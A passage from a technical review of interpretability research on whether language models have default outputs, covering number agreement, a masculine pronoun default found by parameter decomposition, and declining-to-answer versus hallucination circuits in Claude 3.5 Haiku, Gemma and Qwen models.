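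Stereotypically female job titles didn't have this effect. Even without the decoder's intercept, the contribution of a subject such as "nurse" favoured "he" in 75.6 per cent of the sentences where both people had such jobs. Some of this preference may come from the intercepts inside the network rather than the word itself, because the subject's score includes its interactions with them.

Here the default does match the raw frequencies, since "he" was nearly four times as common as "she" in the training text. Bushnaq and colleagues later proposed the same default for a small transformer. Jumelet and colleagues repeated their experiments on another language model, by Józefowicz and colleagues, and reported similar results, but gave figures only for the first model.

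### Attribution and ablation

All of this evidence comes from attribution. Although the paper uses the phrase "pruning information", the LSTM read each sentence as usual and the method divided up the result afterwards. The experiments did not remove a cue from the running network to see what it would predict.

The intercepts-only score measures b, the logit difference with no cue present, only imperfectly, because the words still control the gates that act on the intercepts. In short sentences such as "The athletes approve", that score favoured the singular verb after 97.3 per cent of singular subjects and 67.3 per cent of plural ones. Constants alone couldn't produce that gap, so some information about the subject must enter through the gates.

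Lakretz and colleagues, whose study supplied the test sentences, set each of the same network's 1,300 units to zero in turn and found two that mattered far more than the rest. Zeroing one affected only sentences with plural subjects, and zeroing the other affected only sentences with singular subjects.

| Subject, distractor | Intact | Plural unit removed | Singular unit removed |
|---|---|---|---|
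| Singular, singular | 99.2% | Little change | Little change |
| Singular, plural | 87.2% | Little change | 54.2% |
| Plural, singular | 92.0% | 48.0% | Little change |
| Plural, plural | 99.0% | 78.3% | Little change |

The rows in which both nouns have the same number fit a singular default, since removing the singular unit did not hurt accuracy there but removing the plural unit did. The mixed rows fit less well. A network that simply defaulted to the singular wouldn't need a singular unit to resist a plural distractor, but this one did. And when the plural unit was removed and the distractor was singular, a strong default should have pushed accuracy well below 50 per cent, because nothing obvious still favoured the plural except the decoder's intercept. Instead, the network chose the two verb forms about equally often. It seems to combine a bias towards the singular with some symmetric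 competition over longer distances.

### Number agreement in transformers

Jumelet later adapted the decomposition to transformers and, in *diagNNose* (2020), applied it to an error by DistilRoBERTa, a small model that fills in missing words. After "The athletes above Barbara", the model preferred "approves" to "approve" because the contribution of "athletes" was too small to outweigh the other contributions. On sentences of this type, the model was right 32.4 per cent of the time with a plural subject and 81.5 per cent with a singular one. This gap may reflect a singular default, but "Barbara" is also singular and could have caused the errors by itself.

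Causal experiments have since found a similar asymmetry in several transformers, though not in all of them. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, studied three models with sparse autoencoders, a type of sparse dictionary method. They took pairs such as "The man in the park" and "The men in the park" and changed one feature of the subject noun to its value in the other sentence. They then measured how far this moved the model's preference between singular and plural verbs, where 0 means no change and 1 means the preference moved all the way to that of the other sentence. These are the results for the strongest feature in each model:

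| Model | Making a plural noun singular | Making a singular noun plural |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.33 | 0.67 |

In the Pythia and Gemma models, removing the plural cue had a larger effect than adding it, as one would expect if the singular needs no cue. In Llama, adding the cue had the larger effect. The paper nonetheless classifies all three as having a default singular, because nearly every relevant feature found in their embeddings responded to plural nouns, and only one, in Llama, responded to singular nouns.

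That argument is weaker than the intervention. A sparse autoencoder has a constant offset of its own, which could absorb whatever most nouns have in common, including singular number. Solinsky and Pakhomov also acknowledge that many of their features probably overlap. In Pythia, on sentences with a relative clause, the separate effects of removing eight plural features add up to 3.6 times the whole difference between the singular and plural sentences, so the effects can't be independent shares of that difference.

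The researchers found that plural nouns in Pythia-70m override the default mainly by suppressing a feature that promotes singular verbs and is active by default. Other features promote plural verbs directly, but they matter less. The researchers did not identify what activates the singular feature, which would have required comparing prompts that call for a verb with prompts that don't. They also found that when other words separated the subject from the verb, a singular feature and a plural feature had opposite effects on a third feature, which promotes plural verbs.

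An earlier Gemma model looks more symmetric. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found an attention head that writes the subject's number along a single direction, and a neuron that reads it. A positive activation of the neuron promotes plural verbs and suppresses singular ones, and a negative activation does the opposite. The model could still have a default, but it would only show up in a test with neither a singular nor a plural cue.

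*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a test. It isolates a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head in Pythia-1b for sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are". Ten of the neurons act on the subject noun. They respond strongly to plural nouns, but their activations on singular nouns are similar to those on words that aren't nouns.

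The same team examined earlier checkpoints of this model and of ten smaller ones. Before the models learned agreement, they favoured singular verbs whatever the subject. By training step 2,000 of 143,000, the smaller models' median accuracy was 96.9 per cent.

The team's ablation of the finished circuit can't show whether that early default is still present. Replacing the circuit's activations with their averages removed 78 per cent of Pythia-1b's preference for the correct verb, but those averages came from equal numbers of singular and plural subjects. That balance would hide a default, as a balanced dataset did in Model A.

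## "His" as the default pronoun in a small transformer

Jumelet and colleagues divided up their LSTM's output after the network had run. Removing a cue from a running network tests for a default more directly. Bushnaq and colleagues did something close to this for "his" and "her" by removing small pieces of a transformer's weights and running the model without them. The transformer has four layers and 67 million parameters, and they trained it on part of the Pile, a large collection of text.

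### Splitting the weights into pieces

Many circuit studies remove whole attention heads or neurons. But several heads can share one computation, and one neuron can take part in several unrelated ones. The team's method, adversarial parameter decomposition, looks for units in the weights instead. It rewrites each weight matrix W as a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix uvᵀ. It takes the dot product of the incoming activation with v and outputs u scaled by the result. If v picked out female nouns and u pointed towards "her", the subcomponent would promote "her" whenever a female noun came in. The remainder Δ, which training keeps small, makes the sum exact.

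The team decomposed all 24 matrices in the attention and MLP layers but left the embedding and unembedding whole. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, and the decomposition used about 10,000. On average, 205 of these matter at each token.

A second network uses the model's activations to estimate each subcomponent's causal importance, g, at every token, on a scale from 0 to 1. A value of 0 means that removing the subcomponent, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged, and a value of 1 means that removing it changes the output. Training rewards low values but penalises any change in the output caused by weakening or removing subcomponents rated unimportant.

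### Random and adversarial masks

To test these estimates, the team multiplies each subcomponent by a mask:

m = g + (1 − g)r, where r is between 0 and 1

A subcomponent with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, while one with g = 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1, depending on r. Setting r to 0 everywhere, which I'll call plain masking, removes all the unimportant subcomponents at once.

 Stochastic masking draws each r at random. Adversarial masking uses an optimiser to search for the values of r that change the output most.

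The adversarial search detects pairs of subcomponents that cancel each other out. Suppose one adds 3 to the logit for "his" and the other subtracts 3 from it. Removing both changes nothing, so plain masking would class both as unimportant. An adversary would remove only one, which would change the logit and show that both matter. A default and its override oppose each other in the same way, so plain masking could discard both.

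The paper's other case study shows how much plain masking can miss. After "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing the layer-1 attention outputs at "v" from the intact model cut this to 0.015, so the model needs them. Removing them from the circuit the team had found left the probability at about 1.000 under plain masking but cut it to 0.021 under adversarial masking.

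The decomposition withstands only a limited attack. The masked model's output differed from the original's by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 40.2 after 320 steps, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents strongly affect the output. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, because the unused parts of a network produce small random effects that mostly cancel, and a strong enough adversary could keep only those that push in one direction. They haven't settled how much robustness is enough.

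### Two routes to "her"

To study a single prediction, the team recalculated the causal importances for the prompt "The princess lost". They searched for the fewest subcomponents that would still give "her" a high probability under both stochastic and adversarial masks. The adversary took four steps and could tune only subcomponents that initially had some importance on the prompt.

The search kept 150 subcomponents. The team then estimated how strongly each subcomponent directly influenced each later one by multiplying the earlier one's activation by the rate at which the later one responds to it. Two routes made the largest positive contributions to "her".

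One route carries femaleness, starting at "princess", where two subcomponents of the layer-0 MLP respond to the noun. The second responds to female names and text about women, but also to some unrelated contexts, perhaps scientific ones. Layer-3 attention then copies the signal to "lost", where an output subcomponent promotes "her".

The parts of layer 3 that determine where to attend are active on almost every token and mostly direct attention to the previous one. The model therefore doesn't seem to search for the verb's subject here. "Princess" happens to come right before "lost", and a sentence such as "The princess who ruled the island lost" might need a different mechanism.

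The other route, which raises the scores of pronouns, starts at "lost" and runs through the MLPs in layers 0 and 2. Its verb detector depends on context as well as spelling. In "I'd like to do something like this", one of the detector's subcomponents is important at the first "like", which is a verb, but not at the second.

The team also ran a search with only plain masking. It kept six subcomponents, which correspond almost exactly to the strongest parts of the same two routes. The table compares the probability of the correct pronoun in each case, including a larger graph for "The prince lost".

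| Subcomponents kept | Intact model | Plain | Stochastic | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Princess", 150 | 0.586 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| "Princess", 6 | 0.586 | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
| "Prince", 160 | 0.512 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

Under plain masking, all three graphs give the right pronoun a higher probability than the intact model does. The searches rewarded a high probability for that pronoun, not a match with the intact model's probability, so they did not reward keeping anything that works against the pronoun. If the model has a pathway that pushes towards "his" on the princess prompt, a search that rewards "her" would leave it out.

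Adversarial masking can switch such pathways back on. The 150 subcomponents include enough of the override to keep the probability of "her" at 0.443, but with only the six, it collapses. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the six fail to suppress pathways leading to other outputs. They don't report which words become more likely when "her" becomes less likely, so the collapse isn't evidence of a shift to "his" in particular.

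The six-part graph also works on a similar prompt. With "lady" in place of "princess", it again gave "her" a probability of 0.895 under plain masking, but stochastic masking reduced this to 0.275.

### The prince graph and the case for a default

The "princess" graph has 150 subcomponents and the "prince" graph has 160. They share 95 at the same positions, including the route from "lost", but the "prince" graph lacks the subcomponents that carried femaleness. The team used a weaker penalty on size for "prince", so the difference in size probably means little.

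Plain masking again reduced the graph to six subcomponents. The two small graphs have a similar layout but no subcomponents in common, as the paper's own index numbers show:

| Location | "Princess" graph | "Prince" graph |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-0 MLP, at the noun | 327, 3473 | 2822, 3455 |
| Layer-3 attention, reading from the noun | 676 | 1010 |
| Layer-3 attention, writing at "lost" | 281 | 776 |
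| MLP, at "lost" | 401, 773 (layer 2) | 3063, 1189 (layer 0) |

Two interventions support the idea of a masculine default. When the team removed only subcomponent 281, which writes the female signal at "lost", the model's top prediction after "The princess lost" changed from "her" to "his". The model also predicted "his" when they ran the same prompt with only the six subcomponents from the "prince" graph.

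The paper also examines the text that activates the four subcomponents leading from "prince". These seem less specific to gender than their counterparts in the "princess" graph, activating more often in male contexts but also in female ones. According to the paper, this "suggests" that the male pronoun is the default "unless actively contradicted", and the swapped graph reinforces that hypothesis.

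The ablation is the better evidence of the two. It leaves nearly all of the network in place, including any weaker signals of femaleness that subcomponent 281 doesn't carry, and "his" is still the top prediction. But the paper gives no probability for "his" after the ablation. A narrow lead would also fit symmetric competition in which a small, unrelated effect favored "his".

The bracket study does report what replaced the lost prediction. Removing the layer-2 attention outputs at "v" lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.02 and raised that of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279. Without information about which bracket was open, the model seemed to shift towards a more common one. The paper doesn't describe this as a default, but a similar result for "his" would be useful evidence.

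### A symmetric model that gives the same results

The swapped graph is harder to interpret because the team chose its six subcomponents for producing "his". That choice excluded the route that carries femaleness, so it would have been surprising if the model had predicted "her".

The result counts against Model B, the earlier example of symmetric competition, whose male pathway would favor neither pronoun after "princess". But "prince" and "princess" are similar words, so a pathway that responds to one may also respond to the other.

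A hypothetical Model C has no default but has less selective cues. Its male pathway adds 3.0 to the score for "his" over "her" after "prince" and 1.5 after "princess". Its female pathway subtracts 3.0 after "princess" and 1.5 after "prince". The model therefore scores +1.5 on the prince prompt and −1.5 on the princess prompt, as Models A and B do. The next table shows how the three models would respond to the team's tests and to their mirror images, assuming that Model A's "prince" graph contains the default pathway as well as the male cue.

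| Test | Model A (default) | Model B | Model C | Bushnaq and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princess prompt, female pathway removed | +1.0 | 0 | +1.5 | "his" |
| Princess prompt, only the "prince" graph | +1.0 | 0 | +1.5 | "his" |
| Prince prompt, male pathway removed | +1.0 | 0 | −1.5 | Not reported |
| Prince prompt, only the "princess" graph | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | Not reported |
| Subject with no gender cue | +1.0 | 0 | 0 | Not reported |

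Both published results fit Model C as well as they fit Model A. The most useful missing test is probably removing subcomponent 776 from the intact model on the prince prompt. If "his" is the default, it should remain more likely than "her" after the removal, whereas under Model C "her" would become more likely.

The case study and its footnotes don't include the reverse swap, in which the "princess" graph runs on the prince prompt, or a test with a neutral subject. The test with "lady" shows that the female route works for more than one female noun, but not what happens without a gender cue.

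The main evidence against Model C is the team's description of what activates each route. Model C treats the two routes as equally unselective, but the team found that the male route responded more broadly. This favours a default, although the description depends on reading examples. One subcomponent in the female route also had several apparently unrelated uses. The female route's absence from the larger "prince" graph is less informative, because a search for subcomponents that support "his" would leave that route out even if it were active and pushing towards "her".

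### What the masks leave in place

The six-part "prince" graph isn't robust to adversarial masking, so it can't be a full account of how the model predicts "his". But this doesn't refute the claim that "his" is the default, because no "his" graph could pass an unrestricted adversarial test on the princess prompt. One permitted setting of the masks restores every missing subcomponent, which gives very nearly the original model, and the original model predicts "her" on that prompt.

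A fairer test would keep the female route switched off and let the adversary vary everything else. If "his" still scored clearly higher than "her", the default would not depend on a convenient choice of what else to remove. The team would also need to identify the whole female route, because the adversary could use any remaining part to restore "her".

The part of the model that the team did not decompose may also affect the choice of pronoun. The embedding of "lost" still reaches the unembedding when every subcomponent is off, and this direct path could favour one pronoun. The case study does not report running the model with no subcomponents, or with only the route from "lost". Comparing these two runs would show how much of the preference for "his" comes from the direct path and how much from the route.

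Bushnaq and colleagues point out that masking weights avoids having to choose a replacement activation, such as a mean over other prompts. This prevents the false default that an unbalanced dataset can create. But removing a subcomponent still sets its contribution to zero, which may not be neutral. In the bracket study, removing one layer-3 output subcomponent that acts like a constant essentially destroyed the prediction. The team thinks this happened because the subcomponent helps set the usual size of later activations. Removing the other layer-3 outputs only lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.498.

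Constants of this kind are an obvious place for a default, but the method may have difficulty separating them. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader asked whether the method relies on each subcomponent mattering for only a few tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues replied that it can find subcomponents used almost everywhere, such as those that direct attention to the previous token, but that it would struggle to separate many circuits in one layer if every token used all of them. The method could therefore mix up a general push towards "his" with other constant effects, whereas the female cue is easier to isolate because it is active only some of the time.

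Another decomposition of the same model might also divide the routes differently. When the team repeated the procedure from a different random start, the closest matches between subcomponents had an average cosine similarity of 0.28, up from 0.01 before training, where 1 would mean the same direction. The two runs therefore found related but far from identical subcomponents, and the team isn't sure that a single correct decomposition exists. Repeating the pronoun tests on several decompositions would show whether the preference for "his" depends on how the method divided the model.

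Two experiments, neither involving pronouns, give some evidence that the pieces can correspond to useful parts of the model. Bushnaq and colleagues changed what one subcomponent writes so that the model would complete emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked, though conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples gave a better balance between the intended change and side effects. In *Fine-tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same 67-million-parameter model, performance improved once the author trained only the one subcomponent whose description mentioned only German.

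### Testing a neutral subject

One could measure the default without removing anything from the network by using a subject with no gender cue. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* includes such a subject in a pronoun task for GPT-2 small. The model completes sentences such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", and the counterfactual prompt replaces the name with "That person". This removes the gender cue instead of reversing it, so the model's preference between "he" and "she" after "That person" directly estimates b for that sentence.

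The same approach would work for "The child lost" or "The visitor lost", but comparing only "her" with "his" would give the feminine form an advantage unrelated to the model's default gender. "Her" can be possessive, as in "lost her crown", or an object, as in "lost her", while the masculine forms are separate words, "his" and "him". "Their" could also be more likely than either after a neutral noun, in which case "his" might be the default between the two gendered pronouns but not the model's default prediction overall.

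Testing the model on neutral prompts would show whether it has a preference for "his", but not how it produces that preference. The prompts would also need to vary the verb, because the existing evidence for a default in the Goodfire model comes from one pair of nouns and one verb. Even a clear preference for "his" after "lost" might not hold after "found" or "loved".

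## Declining to answer as the default, and familiar names that switch it off

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the default may be to decline to answer, which is a whole type of response rather than a single word like the possible default in the pronoun study. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, conclude that a user's question activates features that push the model to decline, and that the model answers only when features for a familiar name or topic inhibit those features. In a plain-language summary, Anthropic described declining as Claude's default behaviour and called this counter-intuitive.

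The team uses the same circuit to explain some hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. If a name is familiar enough to switch off the default but the model lacks the requested fact, the model guesses. Studies of smaller open models give this account mixed support, and one argues that a Qwen model has the opposite default.

### Attribution graphs

Lindsey and colleagues found the circuit with attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another on a single prompt. Haiku's neurons are hard to interpret, so the team replaced its MLP layers in the analysis with a cross-layer transcoder, trained to approximate the layers' output using 30 million features. Only a small share of these features are active at once.

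The substitute doesn't reproduce Haiku's activations exactly, so for each prompt the team adds error nodes, which make up the difference but have no interpretation. The team also copies Haiku's attention patterns and holds them fixed, so a graph can't show why a head attended to one word and not another. The resulting replacement model applies only to that prompt.

The team then calculates how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. They remove the features that contribute least, group the rest by meaning, and draw a graph of the main routes to the answer. The graph is a hypothesis about Haiku, which they test by raising or lowering groups of features in Haiku itself. They found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes.

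### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

The two main prompts ask which sport a person plays and request a one-word answer. For Michael Jordan, Haiku answers "Basketball". For Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognise, it apologises and says it can't find a record of him.

In the graph for the start of the apology, features related to sport push Haiku to name a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features has a stronger effect. These features are also active in text where the Assistant, the character Haiku plays in conversation, questions a user's premise or lacks the information to reply. Part of their input comes from features that respond to almost any prompt in the Human/Assistant format, the layout of a conversation with a chatbot. Lindsey and colleagues therefore think that declining is the default.

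The rest comes from features for unfamiliar names. The word fragments in "Michael Batkin" and a general feature for first names activate them. The team infers that these features are also on by default whenever a name appears, until something identifies the name as familiar.

On the Jordan prompt, the "can't answer" features are weak or inactive. Features specific to Michael Jordan activate more general ones for known entities and known answers, which inhibit the "can't answer" group. The override therefore acts early and stops the default pathway from producing its output. The word "Basketball" has to come from what the model has stored about Jordan, not from the override. In this respect the override resembles the gate Minder and colleagues found more than the femaleness signal in the pronoun study, which promoted "her" directly.

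The team tested the circuit by changing these features in Haiku. Raising the known-answer and known-entity features on the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, chess in one case. Inhibiting the known-answer features on the Jordan prompt sometimes made it output words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball". But activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan prompt did not make the model decline.

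The Jordan test comes closest to removing a cue to see whether the default returns. However, in the paper's introductory example, inhibiting a feature means setting it to a negative multiple of its usual value. If the team did the same here, they did more than remove the cue. Model B, the earlier example of symmetric competition, has no default, yet reversing the male noun's contribution from +1.5 to −1.5 would make it predict "her". The tie would appear only if the contribution were set to zero.

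Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they got interesting effects only with interventions that were strong relative to the features' normal activations. They take this as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism.

The Batkin prompt isn't quite a neutral test either, because an invented name may itself be a cue. A stricter test would set both the familiar-name and unfamiliar-name features to zero and check whether Haiku still declines. The best evidence for a default so far is the input from the general conversation features, which should be present whatever the name, though this evidence comes from the replacement model.

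The default also depends on the format. Without the Human/Assistant layout, Haiku continues "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". The weights are the same with or without the layout, so declining is the default only within a conversation. One could equally say that the model guesses by default and the conversation format overrides this. In the earlier notation, the format contributes to b, as the word "lost" does in the pronoun example.

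### Hallucination as failed suppression

When the team asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. When they asked for one by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, Haiku declined.

Several of the known-answer and known-entity features from the Jordan prompt were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and they inhibited the features for declining. When the team suppressed these shared features strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and Haiku declined. The known-answer features were inactive for Batson. Turning them on made Haiku hallucinate, and stronger interventions had a larger effect.

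On this account, the familiarity of a name determines whether the model answers, and a separate process has to supply the fact. The two usually go together, but a model can recognise a researcher's name without having stored the titles of his papers. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction for four newer open models. It describes classifiers trained on the models' activations to separate real entities from fabricated ones, and warns that a model can register that an entity exists while having no usable facts about it. Simple classifiers given only the spelling of the names also reached an AUROC of up to 0.786 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation), so some of the apparent familiarity may be spelling.

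The Karpathy case is a plausible example of failed suppression, but it is only one example. An invented name should leave the default in place, so the case also can't explain why a model would answer a question about someone who doesn't exist, as smaller models often do.

### Known and unknown entities in Gemma 2

Lindsey and colleagues relate their circuit to earlier work on Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for features that distinguish names the model has facts about from names it doesn't. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had the base model, the version before instruction tuning, complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it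 got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest.

The team then used sparse autoencoders to find features at the last token of each name. For each feature, they calculated how much more often it was active on known entities than on unknown ones, or the reverse. To find features that worked across entity types, they scored each feature by its worst result on any type, then picked the highest-scoring one for known entities and the highest-scoring one for unknown entities. They excluded features that were active on more than 2 per cent of random tokens. The unknown-entity feature they chose responds to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and the song "Turquoise Submarine".

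They next asked the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model 100 questions about unknown entities. They added each feature's direction to the residual stream at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message, scaled to about twice the length of the residual stream vector. Adding the unknown-entity feature made the model decline almost every question, for all four types of entity. It also made the model decline to say where the basketball player LeBron James was born. Adding the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it made the model invent a career and a birth date for a non-existent player. Results were similar but weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

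The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but their features changed how often the chat model declined, a behaviour that developers teach during fine-tuning. Ferrando and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning repurposed an existing mechanism. The model may have first learned to tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones in pretraining, because this helped it predict text, and later learned to decline when a name was unfamiliar.

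The unknown-entity feature also affects fact retrieval. Certain attention heads in later layers move a fact from the entity's name to the end of the prompt. Adding the feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the entity was known. The feature may therefore weaken the answer as well as strengthen the tendency to decline.

These results are evidence of a cue, but they don't establish that declining is the default. When the team altered the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction, the model refused far less often on unknown entities. If declining needed no cue, removing a signal of unfamiliarity shouldn't have had this effect. Lindsey and colleagues could reply that this signal is part of the default, because the corresponding features in Haiku are on until a familiar name turns them off. To check that reply, someone would need to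 test the unfamiliarity features on prompts that contain no name.

Gemma's ordinary behaviour also counts against a strong default of declining. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) found that the 2-billion-parameter chat model declined only 33.0 per cent of 400 questions about unknown entities. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) used different questions, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and found that the same model made up an answer about 70 per cent of the time.

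This failure doesn't seem to come from mistaking invented names for familiar ones. Galeone and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's activations, and from layer 5 onwards it perfectly separated 50 invented entities from 50 real ones. Many of the invented names sound invented, which makes the test easier. But a single attention head also separated obscure real entities from common ones almost perfectly, so the model has some information about how familiar a name is but doesn't always use it to decline.

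Whether a model declines also depends on the kind of question. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four chat models on 15 relations, such as a company's chief executive or a star's constellation, with 200 prompts about invented subjects for each. For each relation, they also measured how well a linear map could turn the model's representation of a subject into that of the correct answer. The better the map worked, the more often the model answered about an invented subject instead of declining, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84.

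Lu and colleagues suggest that such relations make a plausible answer easy to produce, as when one model placed an invented star in Scorpius. If they are right, a model may hallucinate about an unfamiliar name because the pathway towards an answer is strong. The evidence is only correlational, and relations with a few common answers may also be easier to guess. Still, it suggests that b depends on the relation in the question, so a model could decline by default when asked about chief executives and answer by default when asked about constellations.

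### The same features at normal strength

Adding a vector twice as long as the residual stream is a very large change and may produce behaviour that has little to do with how the model normally works. Che and Li therefore repeated Ferrando and colleagues' steering in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, then tested the feature at values it takes on ordinary text.

The original steering raised the share of questions the model declined from 33.0 to 79.0 per cent. Changing the unknown-entity feature only at the end of the name had a smaller effect. Setting it to a value near the top of its normal range raised the share by 1.5 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Setting it to the value that the original steering reached, which was higher than any in the unedited data, raised the share by 12.0 points.

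The model answers more accurately when a question uses a common name, such as the game "Battlefield Play4Free", than when it uses a rare one, such as "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, accuracy differed by 11.2 percentage points. Copying the whole residual stream at the end of the common name into the rare-name prompt recovered nearly all of this gain, but copying only the known-entity feature recovered none of it.

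Che and Li also swapped values between matched questions about known and unknown entities. They did this for the published features and for a broader direction, the difference between the two groups' average activations. The table gives the effect of each swap as a fraction of the normal gap in how often the model declines.

| What they swapped | Known name given the unknown value: rise in declining | Unknown name given the known value: fall in declining |
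|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Broader direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Broader direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |

None of the four effects in the first two rows was statistically distinguishable from zero. The method can detect large effects, since the same kind of swap with a set of number-agreement features in Pythia-70m had an effect of about 0.95 in both directions. The single features that Ferrando and colleagues chose therefore seem to carry little of the difference between known and unknown names, even though they steer the model strongly.

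The broader directions are more informative about the default, because the two models behave in opposite ways. In Llama, losing the familiarity signal is nearly enough to make the model decline, but gaining it is not enough to make it answer. This would be expected if the model declined by default and answered only when several conditions held, such as a familiar name and a retrieved fact. In Gemma, gaining the signal removes most of the extra refusals, while losing it produces few. This fits a model that answers by default and declines only when several signals agree.

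Che and Li don't draw this conclusion, and there are other explanations. They changed the direction at only one token and one layer, and self-repair could explain the small effect of 0.07 in Llama. But the pattern matches Gemma's tendency to answer most questions about unknown entities.

### Answering as the default in Qwen3-1.7B

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, argues for the opposite default in Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. Kazei asked the model 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Some were about events after its knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data is supposed to end. Some were about obscure facts from before the cutoff, which probably appeared in the training data but which a small model is likely to get wrong.

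| Questions | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known, before the cutoff | 89 | 0 | 54 |
| Obscure, before the cutoff | 51 | 0 | 102 |
| After the cutoff | 95 | 147 | 246 |
| Total | 235 | 147 | 402 |

The model got 156 questions from before the cutoff wrong and declined none of them. For example, it confidently named the wrong winner of the 1968 Academy Award for Best Actor. When it did decline, it nearly always began with words like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Kazei concludes that the model attempts an answer by default and declines only when a cue, apparently a recent date, triggers it.

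Kazei also searched a sparse autoencoder's 32,768 features for ones that distinguish refusals from wrong answers. One feature, which promotes the opening word "As", was active on every refusal. Kazei found no comparable feature for wrong answers, only features for topics and phrasing, and reads this as a sign that a wrong answer is the model's ordinary attempt to answer without the fact it needs. The argument has the same weakness as Solinsky and Pakhomov's case for a singular default, because a sparse autoencoder can miss features. Kazei's accounted for only about half of the variance in the activations examined.

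The steering experiment is a more direct test. Kazei trained a classifier to separate the model's state just before a refusal from its state just before a wrong answer. For 30 questions of each kind, Kazei then added the classifier's direction once, at the last token of the prompt and close to the output. The columns show the size of the added vector relative to the average length of the state, and positive values push towards refusal.

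| Original response and outcome after the push | −1.2 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer: opens like a refusal | 0% | 3% | 10% | 50% | 97% | 100% |
| Wrong answer: becomes a refusal | 10% | 0% | 0% | 13% | 30% | 30% |
| Refusal: remains a refusal | 17% | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Refusal: becomes a wrong answer | 77% | 53% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
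| Correct answer: remains correct | 93% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 57% | 53% |

Pushing the model's activations in the refusal direction made nearly every wrong answer open like a refusal, but only 30 per cent ended as refusals. The rest began with something like "As of 2024" and then answered the question. Kazei got about the same proportion of refusals by forcing the model to start with those words, without changing its activations. The direction therefore seems to control how the response opens, while what follows depends on the words the model has already produced.

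Pushing the other way along this direction turned most refusals into wrong answers and barely affected correct answers. This is the expected result if the model goes back to attempting answers once the cue for declining is gone. But like the interventions in Haiku, a negative push may do more than remove the cue, so setting the value along the direction to neutral would be a better test.

The study's conclusion is also limited because it has one author, covers models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and uses Qwen3-1.7B itself to grade most of the responses. Another model independently regraded all 784 answers and substantially agreed. More importantly, 330 of the questions about later events came from files that Kazei wrote to elicit refusals, and nearly every question about later events names a year. The model declined only questions of this kind, and the set has no invented name comparable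 to Michael Batkin, so the results can't show whether such a name would also make the model decline.

Kazei found that Qwen3-1.7B declined to answer only 1.7 per cent of the questions in a sample from PopQA, a standard set of factual questions that includes many obscure entities. This supports the idea that the model answers by default even when the question contains no recent date.

The other comes from a larger model in the same family. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) gave Qwen3-4B questions in which they had replaced a real name with a fictional one, such as an invented novel in place of *Pride and Prejudice*. Using 64 pairs of questions with real and fictional names, they averaged the model's activations for each kind, took the difference, and added or subtracted the resulting direction on new questions. In some middle layers, adding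 it made the model decline more of the questions about fictional entities, and subtracting it made the model decline fewer. So the model must normally decline some of these questions, but not all. A recent date is probably not the only cue that makes a Qwen3 model decline, although an unfamiliar name doesn't always make it decline.

Refusals of harmful requests may share part of this mechanism. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that these refusals and knowledge-based ones involve a common commitment to refuse and differ sharply only in the final layers.

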